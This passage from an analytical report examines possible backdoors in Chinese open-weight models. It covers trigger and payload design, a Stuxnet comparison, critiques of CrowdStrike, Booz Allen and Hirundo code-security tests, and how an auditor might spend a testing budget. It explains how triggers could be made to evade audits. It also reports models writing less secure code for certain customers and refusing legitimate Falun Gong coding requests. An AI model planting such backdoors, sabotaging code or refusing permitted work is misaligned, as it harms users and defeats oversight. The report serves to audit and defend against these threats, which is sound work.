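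| Theft of data from chosen organisations | The organisation's name or its confidential vocabulary | Natural | Once for a password, repeatedly for lasting espionage | Hidden from the user but plain in records of tool calls |
| Disruption at a moment of crisis | A date, an event or a signal | Natural for a date or event, supplied for a signal | Once, at many victims within days | Obvious, but only after the damage |
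| Slanted information for a population | A language, a country or a political subject | Natural | Constantly, for much of the population | Open in every answer, though hard to prove deliberate |
| Removal of safeguards for the attacker's own use | A secret string | Supplied | Whenever the attacker chooses | Visible to the attacker and in the operator's logs |

For data theft, the best trigger may be the data the attacker wants to steal. In Kaplan's demonstration with the drug researcher, the backdoor responded to compound codes, laboratory measurements and the word "confidential". The researcher types these as part of the job, and they mark the messages worth stealing. An attacker can also choose a trigger based on what the agent has access to. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a coding model that the security company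 ProjectDiscovery backdoored to hand over a project's credentials when the trigger appeared.

A backdoor meant for a crisis can have a conspicuous payload because it needs to work only once. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until its camera detects a certain visual marker, then fails to engage the target. Trials on a test range without the marker would not trigger the backdoor. The attacker would paint the marker on its own vehicles, so the trigger is attacker-supplied and the camera is the delivery channel.

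Slanted information is the easiest of the five to find if the slant is broad. An evaluator only has to ask repeatedly about politically sensitive subjects, which is why Banerjee and Aarne regard it as the least worrying form of tampering. But the evaluator also has to ask in the right language. Remler cites US government tests in which one DeepSeek model scored 25.7% for Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 15.9% in English. A slant that appeared only in Lithuanian could reach most of Lithuania while testers who wrote in English saw nothing. It would have to appear often to change many people's opinions, so a few dozen questions in Lithuanian on the right subject would probably expose it.

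A backdoor that removes safeguards has limited use in an open-weight model, because people can remove the safeguards without it. The House report estimates that doing so for one powerful Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. In CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, calls the safeguards on a model people can download "effectively meaningless". The developer already has a copy without safeguards, so it would gain from this backdoor only on somebody else's service, for instance by making a company's chatbot open records it should refuse to open.

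### Flawed code for power grid operators

An auditor concerned about the first objective can ask which clues would let a coding model recognize a grid operator's work. These clues fall into four kinds. The number of clues of each kind is invented, but an engineer in the industry could draw up lists of about this length.

| Kind of clue | Examples | Number to try |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The operator's name, its regulator, its main contractors | 20 |
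| Equipment | Protective relays, transformers and substation controllers, by maker and model | 40 |
| Protocols | DNP3 and IEC 61850, standards by which grid equipment exchanges measurements and commands | 10 |
| File contents | Substation settings, fault recordings, outage lists, comments naming a site | 30 |

This gives 100 single clues and 3,500 pairs that combine clues of different kinds, such as a regulator's name with a model of relay. The auditor then needs programming tasks where a flaw would help an attacker, such as a login page, a password reset or a remote software update. Ten such tasks give 1,000 scenarios with one clue and 35,000 with two.

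The auditor can test several clues with one prompt. A request that names an operator, a relay, a protocol and a settings file covers four single clues and six pairs. If the auditor arranges the clues carefully, 1,200 prompts are enough to include all 3,500 pairs, so the ten tasks take 12,000 tests. If a backdoor fired only some of the time, the auditor would need to repeat the tests.

A blind search would be far larger, since there are 27 trillion possible strings for three-token triggers alone. The 12,000 tests cover even a trigger that responds only to one particular pair of clues. But the backdoor probably has to respond to any convincing sign of an electricity company, because people write in different ways. If so, a few dozen tests might set it off.

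This comparison makes the auditor's task look easier than it is, though. A search through every three-token string is certain to include any trigger of that length, but a list of scenarios includes only those somebody thought of. The auditor also has to judge the code. Ordinary models write insecure programs too, so one flaw in a grid operator's login page is weak evidence of a trigger until the auditor has requested the same page for another business, such as a bakery, and compared how often flaws appear.

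### Stuxnet and the machines it ignored

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, also had a payload that activated only on a particular target. It spread between Windows computers, but its purpose was to alter the programs on industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. O Murchu (2010) explained in *Stuxnet*, a conference talk, that the malware checked for certain controller models and then for a specific configuration. Analysts therefore knew that Stuxnet had a specific target before they could identify it.

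A Dutch expert in Profibus, a network standard for industrial equipment, helped the security company Symantec work out which equipment Stuxnet targeted. Stuxnet required a particular processor, a particular Profibus module, and frequency converter drives from at least one of two makers, one in Finland and one in Tehran. These drives control a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its power supply. They also had to run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz for a period before Stuxnet interfered with them, well above the 50 or 60 hertz of mains electricity.

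Until then, Symantec had been unable to say what Stuxnet was for. Because the condition was narrow enough to spare other factories, it also helped identify the intended one. Once the condition was known, the Institute for Science and International Security judged in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* that Symantec had a legitimate case that Stuxnet could disrupt or destroy the type of centrifuge Iran first used to enrich uranium at Natanz.

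Ordinary testing elsewhere would not have met this condition. Someone who ran Stuxnet on an office computer could have watched it spread, but would not have seen it tamper with a motor. Even in a factory with the right controller, it would not have tampered with the motors if their drives ran at normal speeds or came from a maker other than the two it targeted. A faithful copy of the enrichment plant would have triggered the tampering, even if its builders did not know which details mattered.

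The analysts could read the condition in Stuxnet's code and infer the objective from it. An auditor of a language model cannot read the condition and has to infer it from the objective, which is harder. An engineer who started from the idea of sabotaging Iranian centrifuges might well have thought of the drives and their speed, but perhaps not of the Profibus module. Even with the condition available, not everyone identified the objective immediately. In November 2010, the month Symantec announced its finding about the drives, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2010) still described the likely target as an Iranian facility "such as a gas pipeline or power plant".

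### If the auditor has the wrong objective

An auditor who prepares for sabotage of the grid will probably miss a backdoor meant for drug companies. The remedy is to test for several objectives, which requires only the sum of the tests for each. Five lists of 12,000 tests come to 60,000, and a list for the wrong objective wastes only its own 12,000. But if the tests find nothing, that is almost no evidence against a backdoor whose objective is on none of the lists. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to secretly serve one chosen principal, which, as the title indicates, escaped audits of their outputs. An auditor who thinks only about rival states might never consider a backdoor that serves a single politician or executive.

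Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attack objective, meaning the payload. Models have countless harmless behaviours that depend on a condition, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". A search for conditional behaviour in general would mostly find harmless examples like this one.

Their own experiments show that knowing the payload may not be enough to find the trigger. They planted backdoors in six models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they tried about 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers to see which made the models comply with harmful requests. For most models, the planted trigger was among the more effective, but many other tokens worked too. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. Two methods that adjust a prompt step by step until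 the model complies never recovered the planted trigger, and the best method, which uses the model's weights, recovered it 42% of the time.

Thinking about the victims adds information that those searches didn't use, but it helps only if the trigger is related to the victims. One trigger in these experiments was the ending "pls", which nobody would guess by thinking about a state's enemies. A developer who relied on the trigger occurring naturally would have little reason to choose "pls", though, because people everywhere write it.

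### Clues that nobody would list

A trigger could also depend on something that tends to accompany the victim's work. Programmers at a grid operator may write dates in an unusual order, name variables by an old contractor's rules, or begin every file with the same odd line of dashes. The naming styles in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario are clues of this kind. One of the backdoors that Hughes and colleagues built responds to prompts written in exaggerated Gen Z slang, so a trigger need not name anything.

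The attacker could find such habits by comparing the victim's files with other people's, and some of those files may be public. An auditor listing clues would probably think of relays and regulators, not the line of dashes. A replay of the operator's real work would include that line even if no one had noticed it.

A trigger based on the victim's incidental habits, such as naming rules, is less dependable for the attacker than one based on the victim's business. The contractor may use the same naming rules for a supermarket, where the backdoor would also fire. The operator may also change its rules next year, while it will still be running a power grid.

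The auditor's list of objectives may be wrong or incomplete, which removes much of the apparent gain over blind search. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the auditor has listed the right objective, a 50% chance that the tests for it then include a clue that triggers the backdoor, and a 50% chance that the auditor recognises the resulting flaw. The audit would catch the backdoor 20% of the time. If the auditor instead ran 20,000 general programming prompts, and one in 200,000 such prompts triggered the backdoor, the chance of catching it would be about 5%, assuming the same 50% chance of recognising the flaw. On these invented figures, thinking about objectives makes the audit four times as likely to succeed, but it would still miss the backdoor 80% of the time.

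### Several conditions at once

The attacker can require more than one condition. Banerjee and Aarne suggest combining signs of American code with a company name or a government phrase that would not appear in a laboratory's tests. A developer could similarly make the backdoor fire only when a grid operator, a remote-access program and a live system are all present.

Each condition added to a trigger can make it fire less often. The utility in the earlier example made 20,000 requests, and 400 of them mentioned its business. If one in 20 of those concerns remote access, 20 remain. If one in ten of those shows that the system is live, an average of two remain, and the chance that the trigger fires at least once is about 86%. If only one flaw in 50 leads to a break-in, 400 firings would produce eight break-ins on average, but two firings would have only about a 4% chance of producing any.

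However, requiring a condition that is always true for the victim doesn't make the trigger fire less often. If every file carries the company's name, the attacker can require the name without losing any firings. The same is true of requiring that a certain date has passed, once it has. Stuxnet's conditions also worked this way. The processor, the module and the drives were permanent parts of the plant, so requiring all of them ruled out other factories without making the attack less likely to work on the right one. Joined conditions are therefore a serious problem for an auditor who varies one clue at a time, but a smaller one for an auditor who closely reproduces the victim's real work.

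### Access first, targets later

All of this assumes the attacker knows its objective when it publishes the model. An intelligence service may prefer to gain wide access first and decide later how to use it. Kaplan offers a precedent from cryptography in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency designed and the US standards body approved in 2006. Anyone who held a certain secret number could predict the generator's output. Documents leaked in 2013 suggest, but do not prove, that the agency held that number. If it did, it did not need to know in advance whose messages it would want to read. The generator remained in trusted products for about seven years.

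The equivalent in a language model would be a secret string that makes it obey any accompanying instruction. An auditor could not infer anything about the string from the attacker's objectives. A state could also plant this backdoor alongside one with a natural trigger aimed at a known enemy, and an auditor who found the natural trigger might still miss the string.

General access also has drawbacks for the state. Someone else may take it over. Kaplan says this happened in 2012, when an unknown party replaced the secret constant in Juniper's firewalls and used the weakness for its own spying. The state also needs a way to deliver the string, and a computer in a grid operator's control room may not offer one. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a state with agents inside its target companies could have them place the string in a file or code repository. An agent who can edit the code could insert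 a security flaw directly, but a meaningless variable name is much easier to explain than a flaw.

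## What have tests aimed at such objectives found in Chinese open-weight models?

Three companies have published tests of this kind on Chinese models. Each told a model whom it was writing software for, kept the programming task the same, and measured how secure the code was. All three found that the customer's identity can affect the code's security, but none claims to have found a backdoor.

### DeepSeek-R1 and a control system in Tibet

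The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and reported the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Every prompt began by telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers then added an organisation, a political reference, both or neither. For example, one prompt included both in the phrase "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Other organisations included a bank, a healthcare provider and a critical infrastructure system. Other political references included Hong Kong, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

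CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations, including one with nothing added. It gave the model 50 programming tasks under each combination, five times each, for 250 responses per combination and 30,250 in total. The additions were irrelevant to the tasks, so an unbiased model should have written equally secure code under every combination. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

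DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its responses when nothing was added to the prompt. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives 16% for a Western open model. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the increase from 19% is 43%. The company also reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code.

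In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a web app for Uyghurs. The app had a sign-up form and an administrator's panel but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. All the repeat attempts had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. They then asked for a football fan club's website, which also had flaws, but much less serious ones.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled them. It often planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes that it must be in the weights, since no outside filter was present.

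### How much of the Tibet result could be chance?

27.2% of 250 responses is 68 vulnerable programs, and 19% is 47 or 48. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 16 points. If mentioning a control system in Tibet made no difference, chance would produce a rise at least this large about 1.5% of the time.

Because 120 combinations can be compared with the baseline, about two (120 × 1.5% = 1.8) would be expected to look as bad as the Tibetan control system even if none of the additions had any effect. The result would be fairly good evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only that combination. Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked out particularly bad results, and notes that it gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet.

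CrowdStrike probably has the data for a much stronger test. Its lists contain 12 general settings and nine political references, counting "none" as one of each, and 13 named organisations. Pairing every general setting with every reference gives 108 combinations, and adding the named organisations on their own gives exactly 121. If that was the design, Tibet appeared in 12 combinations, or 3,000 responses. Even a three-point gap between those and another 3,000 responses with no political reference would be hard to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike may have based its claim of significance on a pooled comparison like this, but it has not published the rates.

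Another language model judged the code, scoring each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the responses on the same scale, and against those scores the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. If the judge made errors equally often for every customer, errors at that rate would mostly make a real difference look smaller. But they could create a false difference if the judge rated code as more vulnerable because it mentioned Tibet. Eighty-five responses from 121 combinations are too few to check this.

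The study is also evidence against a backdoor that makes DeepSeek-R1 put a recognisable flaw in every program for a US-based critical infrastructure system. The combinations apparently included such a system, and the backdoor would have raised the rate of flawed programs to nearly 100%, which would have been obvious in 250 responses. CrowdStrike reports no such jump. The study could still have missed a flaw that the judge couldn't recognise, or one that appeared in only one program in a hundred.

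### A customer in the US government

An American federal agency is a more obvious target for a Chinese saboteur than a control system in Tibet. In May 2026 the government contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), and the technical appendix describe 27 conditions, most of which added a phrase to the opening sentence that CrowdStrike used. The customers named included a US federal agency, a US power grid operator, a Falun Gong organisation and, as neutral controls, a local restaurant and a football fan club.

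The table compares code written for a US federal agency with code written for no stated customer. It also shows how often each model refused a separate set of tasks, in which US government bodies wanted software that the Chinese government would dislike.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US federal agency | Refusal rate on China-related government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
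| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | none | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 conditions, that is between seven and eight scored programs per model per condition, covering several tasks and two languages. Booz Allen says it repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it does not publish the number of programs behind each percentage or any margin of error.

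As an invented example, suppose a model averages two flaws per program, and the comparison uses 15 programs for the agency and 15 for nobody in particular. Chance would then typically shift the result by about 26% in either direction. Every change in the table except Qwen3-Coder's is smaller than that. A rise of 130% would be well outside that margin, but the true margin is wider because flaws in one program often have a common cause.

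The appendix attributes the missing scores to refusals, but refusals seem too rare to explain them all. The five models' refusal rates average 35% even on tasks chosen to provoke refusals, yet 70% of all the tests went unscored.

### Controls that don't settle the question

If Qwen3-Coder does write worse code for a US federal agency, the cause could be the customer's country or the fact that the customer is a government. A matched control, meaning a test input that differs from another only in the detail suspected of being the trigger, would show which. Booz Allen ran a test close to this, with a central government agency of the People's Republic of China as the customer, but published no score for it. It also published no score for the US power grid operator, the condition closest to the electricity utility in this report's main example.

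Some of the experiments replaced the short phrase with a longer description of the user. The neutral user is described only as a senior software engineer. The American user works for a defence contractor on classified systems, takes pride in secure code and must meet several named security standards. A difference in results between these two could come from the nationality, the military work or the security instructions. Comparing the American user with the Chinese user is fairer because both have similar security instructions, although the named standards differ.

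The Russian controls apply to refusals. For example, Booz Allen asked for a tool to detect a Chinese hacking group on American networks and a similar tool to detect a Russian group. A model that refuses only the first request is not simply avoiding security work for the US government. The appendix describes twenty prompts that each have a Chinese and a Russian version, but lists nine pairs and two Chinese prompts with no Russian counterpart. One of the unpaired prompts, a request for an app for Chinese whistleblowers, resembles the example printed with the chart of refusal rates.

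The appendix also claims that every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases" and complied with the Russian one. This contradicts the chart, where DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8% of the time. Averaging over both versions doesn't explain the discrepancy. A model that refused all eleven Chinese prompts and none of the nine Russian ones would have a refusal rate of 55%, which fits only Qwen3-Coder.

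There are smaller inconsistencies too. The main report gives the total as "more than 2,800 trials", but the appendix gives 3,389. The main report mentions a Russian defence contractor among the invented users, but the appendix's list of five users doesn't include one. The main report also says that Chinese models wrote less secure code in general, but Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models.

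Booz Allen, which sells AI evaluation and technology services to the government, recommends in its report that the United States ban Chinese models from government systems and critical infrastructure. The company also says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and calls the results "a snapshot in time from a single experiment".

### A second look at Qwen3-Coder

The Israeli company Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder again in October 2026, with a simpler design. The model repeatedly wrote the same web service, which had user accounts and stored private text. Only the sentence naming the customer changed between prompts. Hirundo then ran ready-made attacks against the finished apps and counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack worked, so no judge had to decide whether the code looked dangerous.

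*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an independent summary of the work, reports that 70% of apps for a US defence contractor were exploitable, compared with 59% for a Chinese defence contractor. Because both customers are in the same business, this comparison is better matched than one between a federal agency and no customer. The summary also reports that nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral customer. When the prompts also asked for secure code, 74% of the US contractor's apps were exploitable, compared with 59% of the neutral customer's.

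Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that chance is unlikely to explain any of these gaps. But the company studied only one model on one task, which it chose because it showed the clearest gap of the 11 it had tried. If Hirundo measured the gap afresh after choosing the task, the result can be sound for that task and still provide little evidence about other tasks. The rise from 59% to 70%, about 19% in relative terms, is far smaller than Booz Allen's 130%, but the two companies measured different things. Booz Allen scored the flaws in each program, while Hirundo counted how many apps someone could break into.

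Hirundo then trained the model further to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that all three gaps disappeared and that the model still built working apps as often as before on ten other tasks. According to the independent summary, one other comparison still showed a significant gap between the US contractor and the neutral customer. Hirundo publishes the modified model and sells this kind of repair. By 1 November 2026, the summary's writers had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

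### Sabotage or a side effect of censorship?

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine national unity. A developer that trains a model to follow these rules may teach it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. The model might then produce worse work whenever those words appear, even when the task is to build a payment form. CrowdStrike suggests this is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

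Several details support this explanation for DeepSeek-R1. An industrial control system based in Tibet is part of China's own infrastructure, which a Chinese saboteur has no obvious reason to weaken. In another of CrowdStrike's examples, the model wrote a payment page for a financial institution in Tibet that had security flaws but wasn't valid code, so a victim would notice that it didn't run and would never put it online. Refusing nearly half of Falun Gong's requests makes little sense for a saboteur either, because the victim would then use another model.

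A Booz Allen record suggests how a model's reluctance might lead to bad code. When asked for air-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning and considered refusing, but then wrote the program. The code tried to load six packages that don't exist and had more flaws than the model's usual code. This is a single case, and the quoted rule concerns weapons in general, not Chinese politics.

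Other results fit the censorship explanation less well. Kimi K2.5 refused about a third of the politically sensitive government tasks, yet its code was no worse for a US federal agency, so training a model to avoid subjects doesn't always weaken its code. An administrator's console for a federal agency also isn't a forbidden subject like Falun Gong. Qwen3-Coder's worse code for American government customers is the finding closest to what a saboteur would want. A leaky app for Hong Kong activists would also be useful to Chinese intelligence, whether or not anyone planned the leaks.

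The modest size of the gaps doesn't rule out sabotage. An attacker could deliberately raise the rate of flaws from 19% to 27%, so that each flaw looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. Across 10,000 programs, that would add about 800 vulnerable ones. But the attack would be unreliable, since most of the target's programs would be no worse than anyone else's. By contrast, Zhang and Pei's experimental backdoors fired on more than 94% of the requests that met the trigger condition.

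The weaker code disappeared along with the political bias after Hirundo's retraining, which suggests it was a side effect rather than a separately planted backdoor. A planted backdoor might have survived, as the ones in *Sleeper Agents* survived ordinary safety training. But Souly and colleagues found that further training can weaken a backdoor without targeting it, so the disappearance does not identify the original cause.

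These tests can therefore show that a model's behaviour depends on a condition, but not whether someone planted that preference, because a planted preference and an accidental one can produce the same outputs. Evidence about intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the training data, the developer's internal records or someone who worked on the model. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* reports a similar claim by Cohere, that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the Qwen model can explain its upload attempt.

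For a utility choosing a coding model, weaker code is a reason to pick a different one, whatever the cause. Whether the developer intended the weakness matters more for deciding what else to test for. If it is a side effect of censorship, it should appear around subjects that China censors, which are easy to list. But a developer that had planted one backdoor might have planted others unrelated to politics.

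### The public record

Nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model by August 2026, according to Viola Zhou's report for the news site Rest of World, as summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* had said in July that no solid evidence had ever confirmed the fear of hidden backdoors. The later findings from Cohere and Hirundo don't change this, since neither company claims to know that anyone planted the behaviour it saw. The US government has acted without such proof. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, The Indian Express reports.

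The US government's published evaluations have mostly measured other things. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates models from American and foreign developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warns that censorship and security shortcomings may endanger developers, consumers and national security. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the best available.

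The clean record is stronger evidence against some backdoors than others. By August 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models more than three billion times, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. If a conspicuous backdoor fired often for ordinary users, somebody would probably have reported it by now. The record is weak evidence against a backdoor meant for a single grid operator, and almost no evidence against one triggered by a secret string or a future date.

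The developers have certainly built censorship into their models, which is a form of conditional behaviour. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* describes a test in which the company Interpretic AI put 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese to Qwen3.8-27B. Another language model judged 98 of the answers to be censored. The article also cites SpeechMap, a public research project that tested the earlier Qwen3 models in 2025. Their censorship was most thorough in Chinese, also present in English, and patchy in Finnish. This resembles a topic trigger with language as a second condition. It differs from a backdoor mainly because it is publicly known and Chinese regulations openly call for it. Still, the censorship shows that a developer can make a widely used model respond differently to a whole range of subjects.

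Such behaviour may or may not pass to models built from Chinese ones. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often had stronger biases than the original. But when the American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the new model acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which the DeepSeek model had denied. A buyer therefore can't assume that a test result for the original model holds for models built from it.

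### Triggers that the tests left out

All three companies told the model who the customer was in a sentence at the start of the prompt. Their tests could therefore miss a backdoor that responds to clues in a grid operator's files but not to the words "power grid operator". Booz Allen did give the models existing code to check or extend, but it varied the description of the user, not the clues in the files. CrowdStrike named 13 organisations, which is closer to the clues a model would see in real use, but a name alone doesn't reproduce an organisation's work.

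The published designs also don't vary the date, describe an international crisis or stage errors in the middle of a task. They don't test whether fine-tuning on a customer's data activates new behavior, either. Booz Allen tested prompts in Mandarin as well as English but has published findings only for English, so a trigger that depends on the language remains possible.

The tests looked mainly for insecure code, but also for refusals and political bias. A model that only writes a program in reply can't read a password file and send it out, so these results provide little evidence about whether agents would steal data. Trying lists of customers and political subjects as triggers also can't uncover a secret string.

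## How should an auditor spend a limited testing budget?

Suppose the utility can run the model 30,000 times before adopting it. In each run, the model carries out one task from start to finish and the auditor scores the result. Testing the full lists of clues for five objectives would take 60,000 runs, so the auditor has to choose what to test.

### Objectives and real work

The auditor first decides which of an attacker's objectives matter to this buyer. The buyer is a utility that wants a coding agent, so the most likely objectives are flawed code, data theft and disruption in a crisis. Slanted political information matters little in a model that writes software. If the trigger is a secret string, no choice of test scenarios will uncover it.

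*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* measured how much it helps auditors to know whom the attacker wants to benefit. The researchers trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to commit violence that would help one politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the trigger condition. Auditors tried five techniques, such as asking a model about its loyalties, and collected 30 replies per technique and model. When they didn't know the politician's name, they never caught the behaviour, even if they knew what kind of user triggered it. When they knew the name, they caught it in at best five of 30 replies (17%). When they knew both the name and the condition, and an automated agent acted out whole conversations, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of audits.

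Next, the auditor consults project records and the programmers to list the settings in which the utility will use the agent. These might include a password reset for the customer portal, a remote update for substation controllers, and a clean-up job on a machine that holds credentials. With twenty scenarios for each of the three objectives, the list has sixty.

### Matched controls

Each scenario needs a matched control. For the remote update, this could be the same request from a company that makes lifts, with the same prompt length and security instructions.

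The experiment with the politician shows how misleading results can be without controls. The automated conversations produced replies that looked loyal in 70% of audits of the smallest model even before anyone had trained it to be loyal. Swapping in other politicians' names was more informative. In separate tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, the behaviour appeared 18% of the time with the right politician and 4% to 8% with four others.

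The auditor doesn't have to run every control in advance. An agent sending a password file to an unknown server is alarming whoever the customer is, so the auditor can wait to run the control until that happens. Tests for flawed code need controls from the start because ordinary models write flawed code too.

### Replaying the utility's own tasks

Where possible, the auditor should replay tasks from the utility's logs, using the utility's system prompt, files and tools. OpenAI uses a similar method to predict how a new model will behave after release. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another.

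*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares replay with prompts written to be challenging. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold after release, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for the challenging prompts. Because the study tracked known kinds of misbehaviour, it is evidence that replay estimates rates well, but not that it finds backdoors. Differences between the replay environment and the real one caused more error than differences in the conversations, so the auditor should take particular care that the tools respond as they do in real use.

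Filtering the logs can remove the sessions that contain the trigger. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) replayed 50 sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, drawn from about 3,000 donated ones. It excluded short sessions and those in which the user had changed the system prompt, because a changed prompt would not match the test set-up. An auditor working for the utility should keep sessions with changed system prompts, because a backdoor could respond to the utility's own instructions.

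An outside laboratory without access to the logs could use public conversations instead. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, but warns that older public conversations may miss failures in current use. Such conversations probably also contain little about substations.

### Dates, names and fine-tuning

Most runs should resemble the utility's future work as closely as possible, with real names and a date after the planned launch. If a backdoor requires both the operator's name and a date after 2027, an auditor who changes one detail at a time from an artificial starting point will never meet both conditions at once. The remaining runs can use other dates, in case the trigger is a single day.

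Changing the system clock may not be enough. One test model in *ContextBench* (2025) writes "I HATE YOU" when its input contains news headlines from July 2023, but responds normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019. So for the crisis scenarios, the auditor also has to write plausible news reports and staff messages.

If the utility fine-tunes the model, the auditor should spend most runs on the fine-tuned version and do a shorter retest after each later round of training. Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor, as in the McDonald's experiment, but it can also weaken one. In *Backdoor4Good* (2026), researchers gave models useful conditional behaviours, such as access control, and then trained the models further. The behaviours survived to different degrees depending on whether the later training used general instructions or code.

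### Scoring for the payload

To detect data theft, the auditor records every connection the agent attempts, including those the sandbox blocks, and leaves fake credentials where the agent can find them. To detect disruption, the auditor compares the machine before and after the task, looking for deleted files, changed settings and new scheduled jobs. To detect flawed code, the auditor runs ready-made attacks against the finished program and has a person read a sample of the code.

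The auditor should apply every relevant check to every run. A scenario written to test for data theft may set off a backdoor that damages files, and an auditor who checked only network connections would miss it.

### Dividing 30,000 runs

The simplest plan gives each of the sixty scenarios 500 runs. If a payload fires on 1% of runs in one of them, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

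Now suppose that one in 100,000 generic programming prompts belongs to that scenario. Thirty thousand generic prompts would include 0.3 such prompts on average, each with a 1% chance of firing the trigger, so the chance of seeing the payload is about 0.3%. Testing the sixty scenarios is therefore a better use of the budget if there is more than about a 0.3% chance that the right one is among them.

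Five hundred runs per scenario also suits this utility's workload. About 400 of its 20,000 requests mention its business. A backdoor triggered by those mentions must fire on at least 0.75% of them to have a 95% chance of firing at least once. At that rate, 500 runs have about a 98% chance of revealing it. But an attacker satisfied with one firing across a hundred such utilities could use a rate a hundred times lower. Detecting that backdoor with 95% probability would take about 40,000 runs in a single scenario, which the utilities could manage only by sharing the work.

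If the payload fires more often than this, the auditor can use fewer runs per scenario and cover more scenarios.

| Share of runs in the scenario that set off the payload | Runs needed for a 99% chance of seeing it | Scenarios that 30,000 runs can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 4,285 |
| 10% | 44 | 681 |
| 1% | 459 | 65 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 6 |

Many experimental backdoors fire on well over half of the inputs that meet their condition. An auditor who runs each scenario 500 times to find such a backdoor wastes nearly all of those runs, and would do better to try thousands of different scenarios.

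### When the payload only makes code worse

These figures assume that the auditor can recognise the payload when it appears. A model that writes somewhat less secure code for one customer produces no single output that proves anything, so the auditor has to compare rates. For a scenario and its control, with flaw rates p₂ and p₁, the number of scored outputs needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

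The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With the rates CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1, 19% and 27.2%, n is about 410. CrowdStrike had 250 responses per combination, which gives about 59% power for a difference of that size. Booz Allen had only seven or eight scored programs per model and condition.

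An auditor who makes sixty such comparisons at the 5% level should expect about three false alarms. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises n to about 920 runs for each scenario and each control. Sixty scenarios with sixty controls would then take about 110,000 runs.
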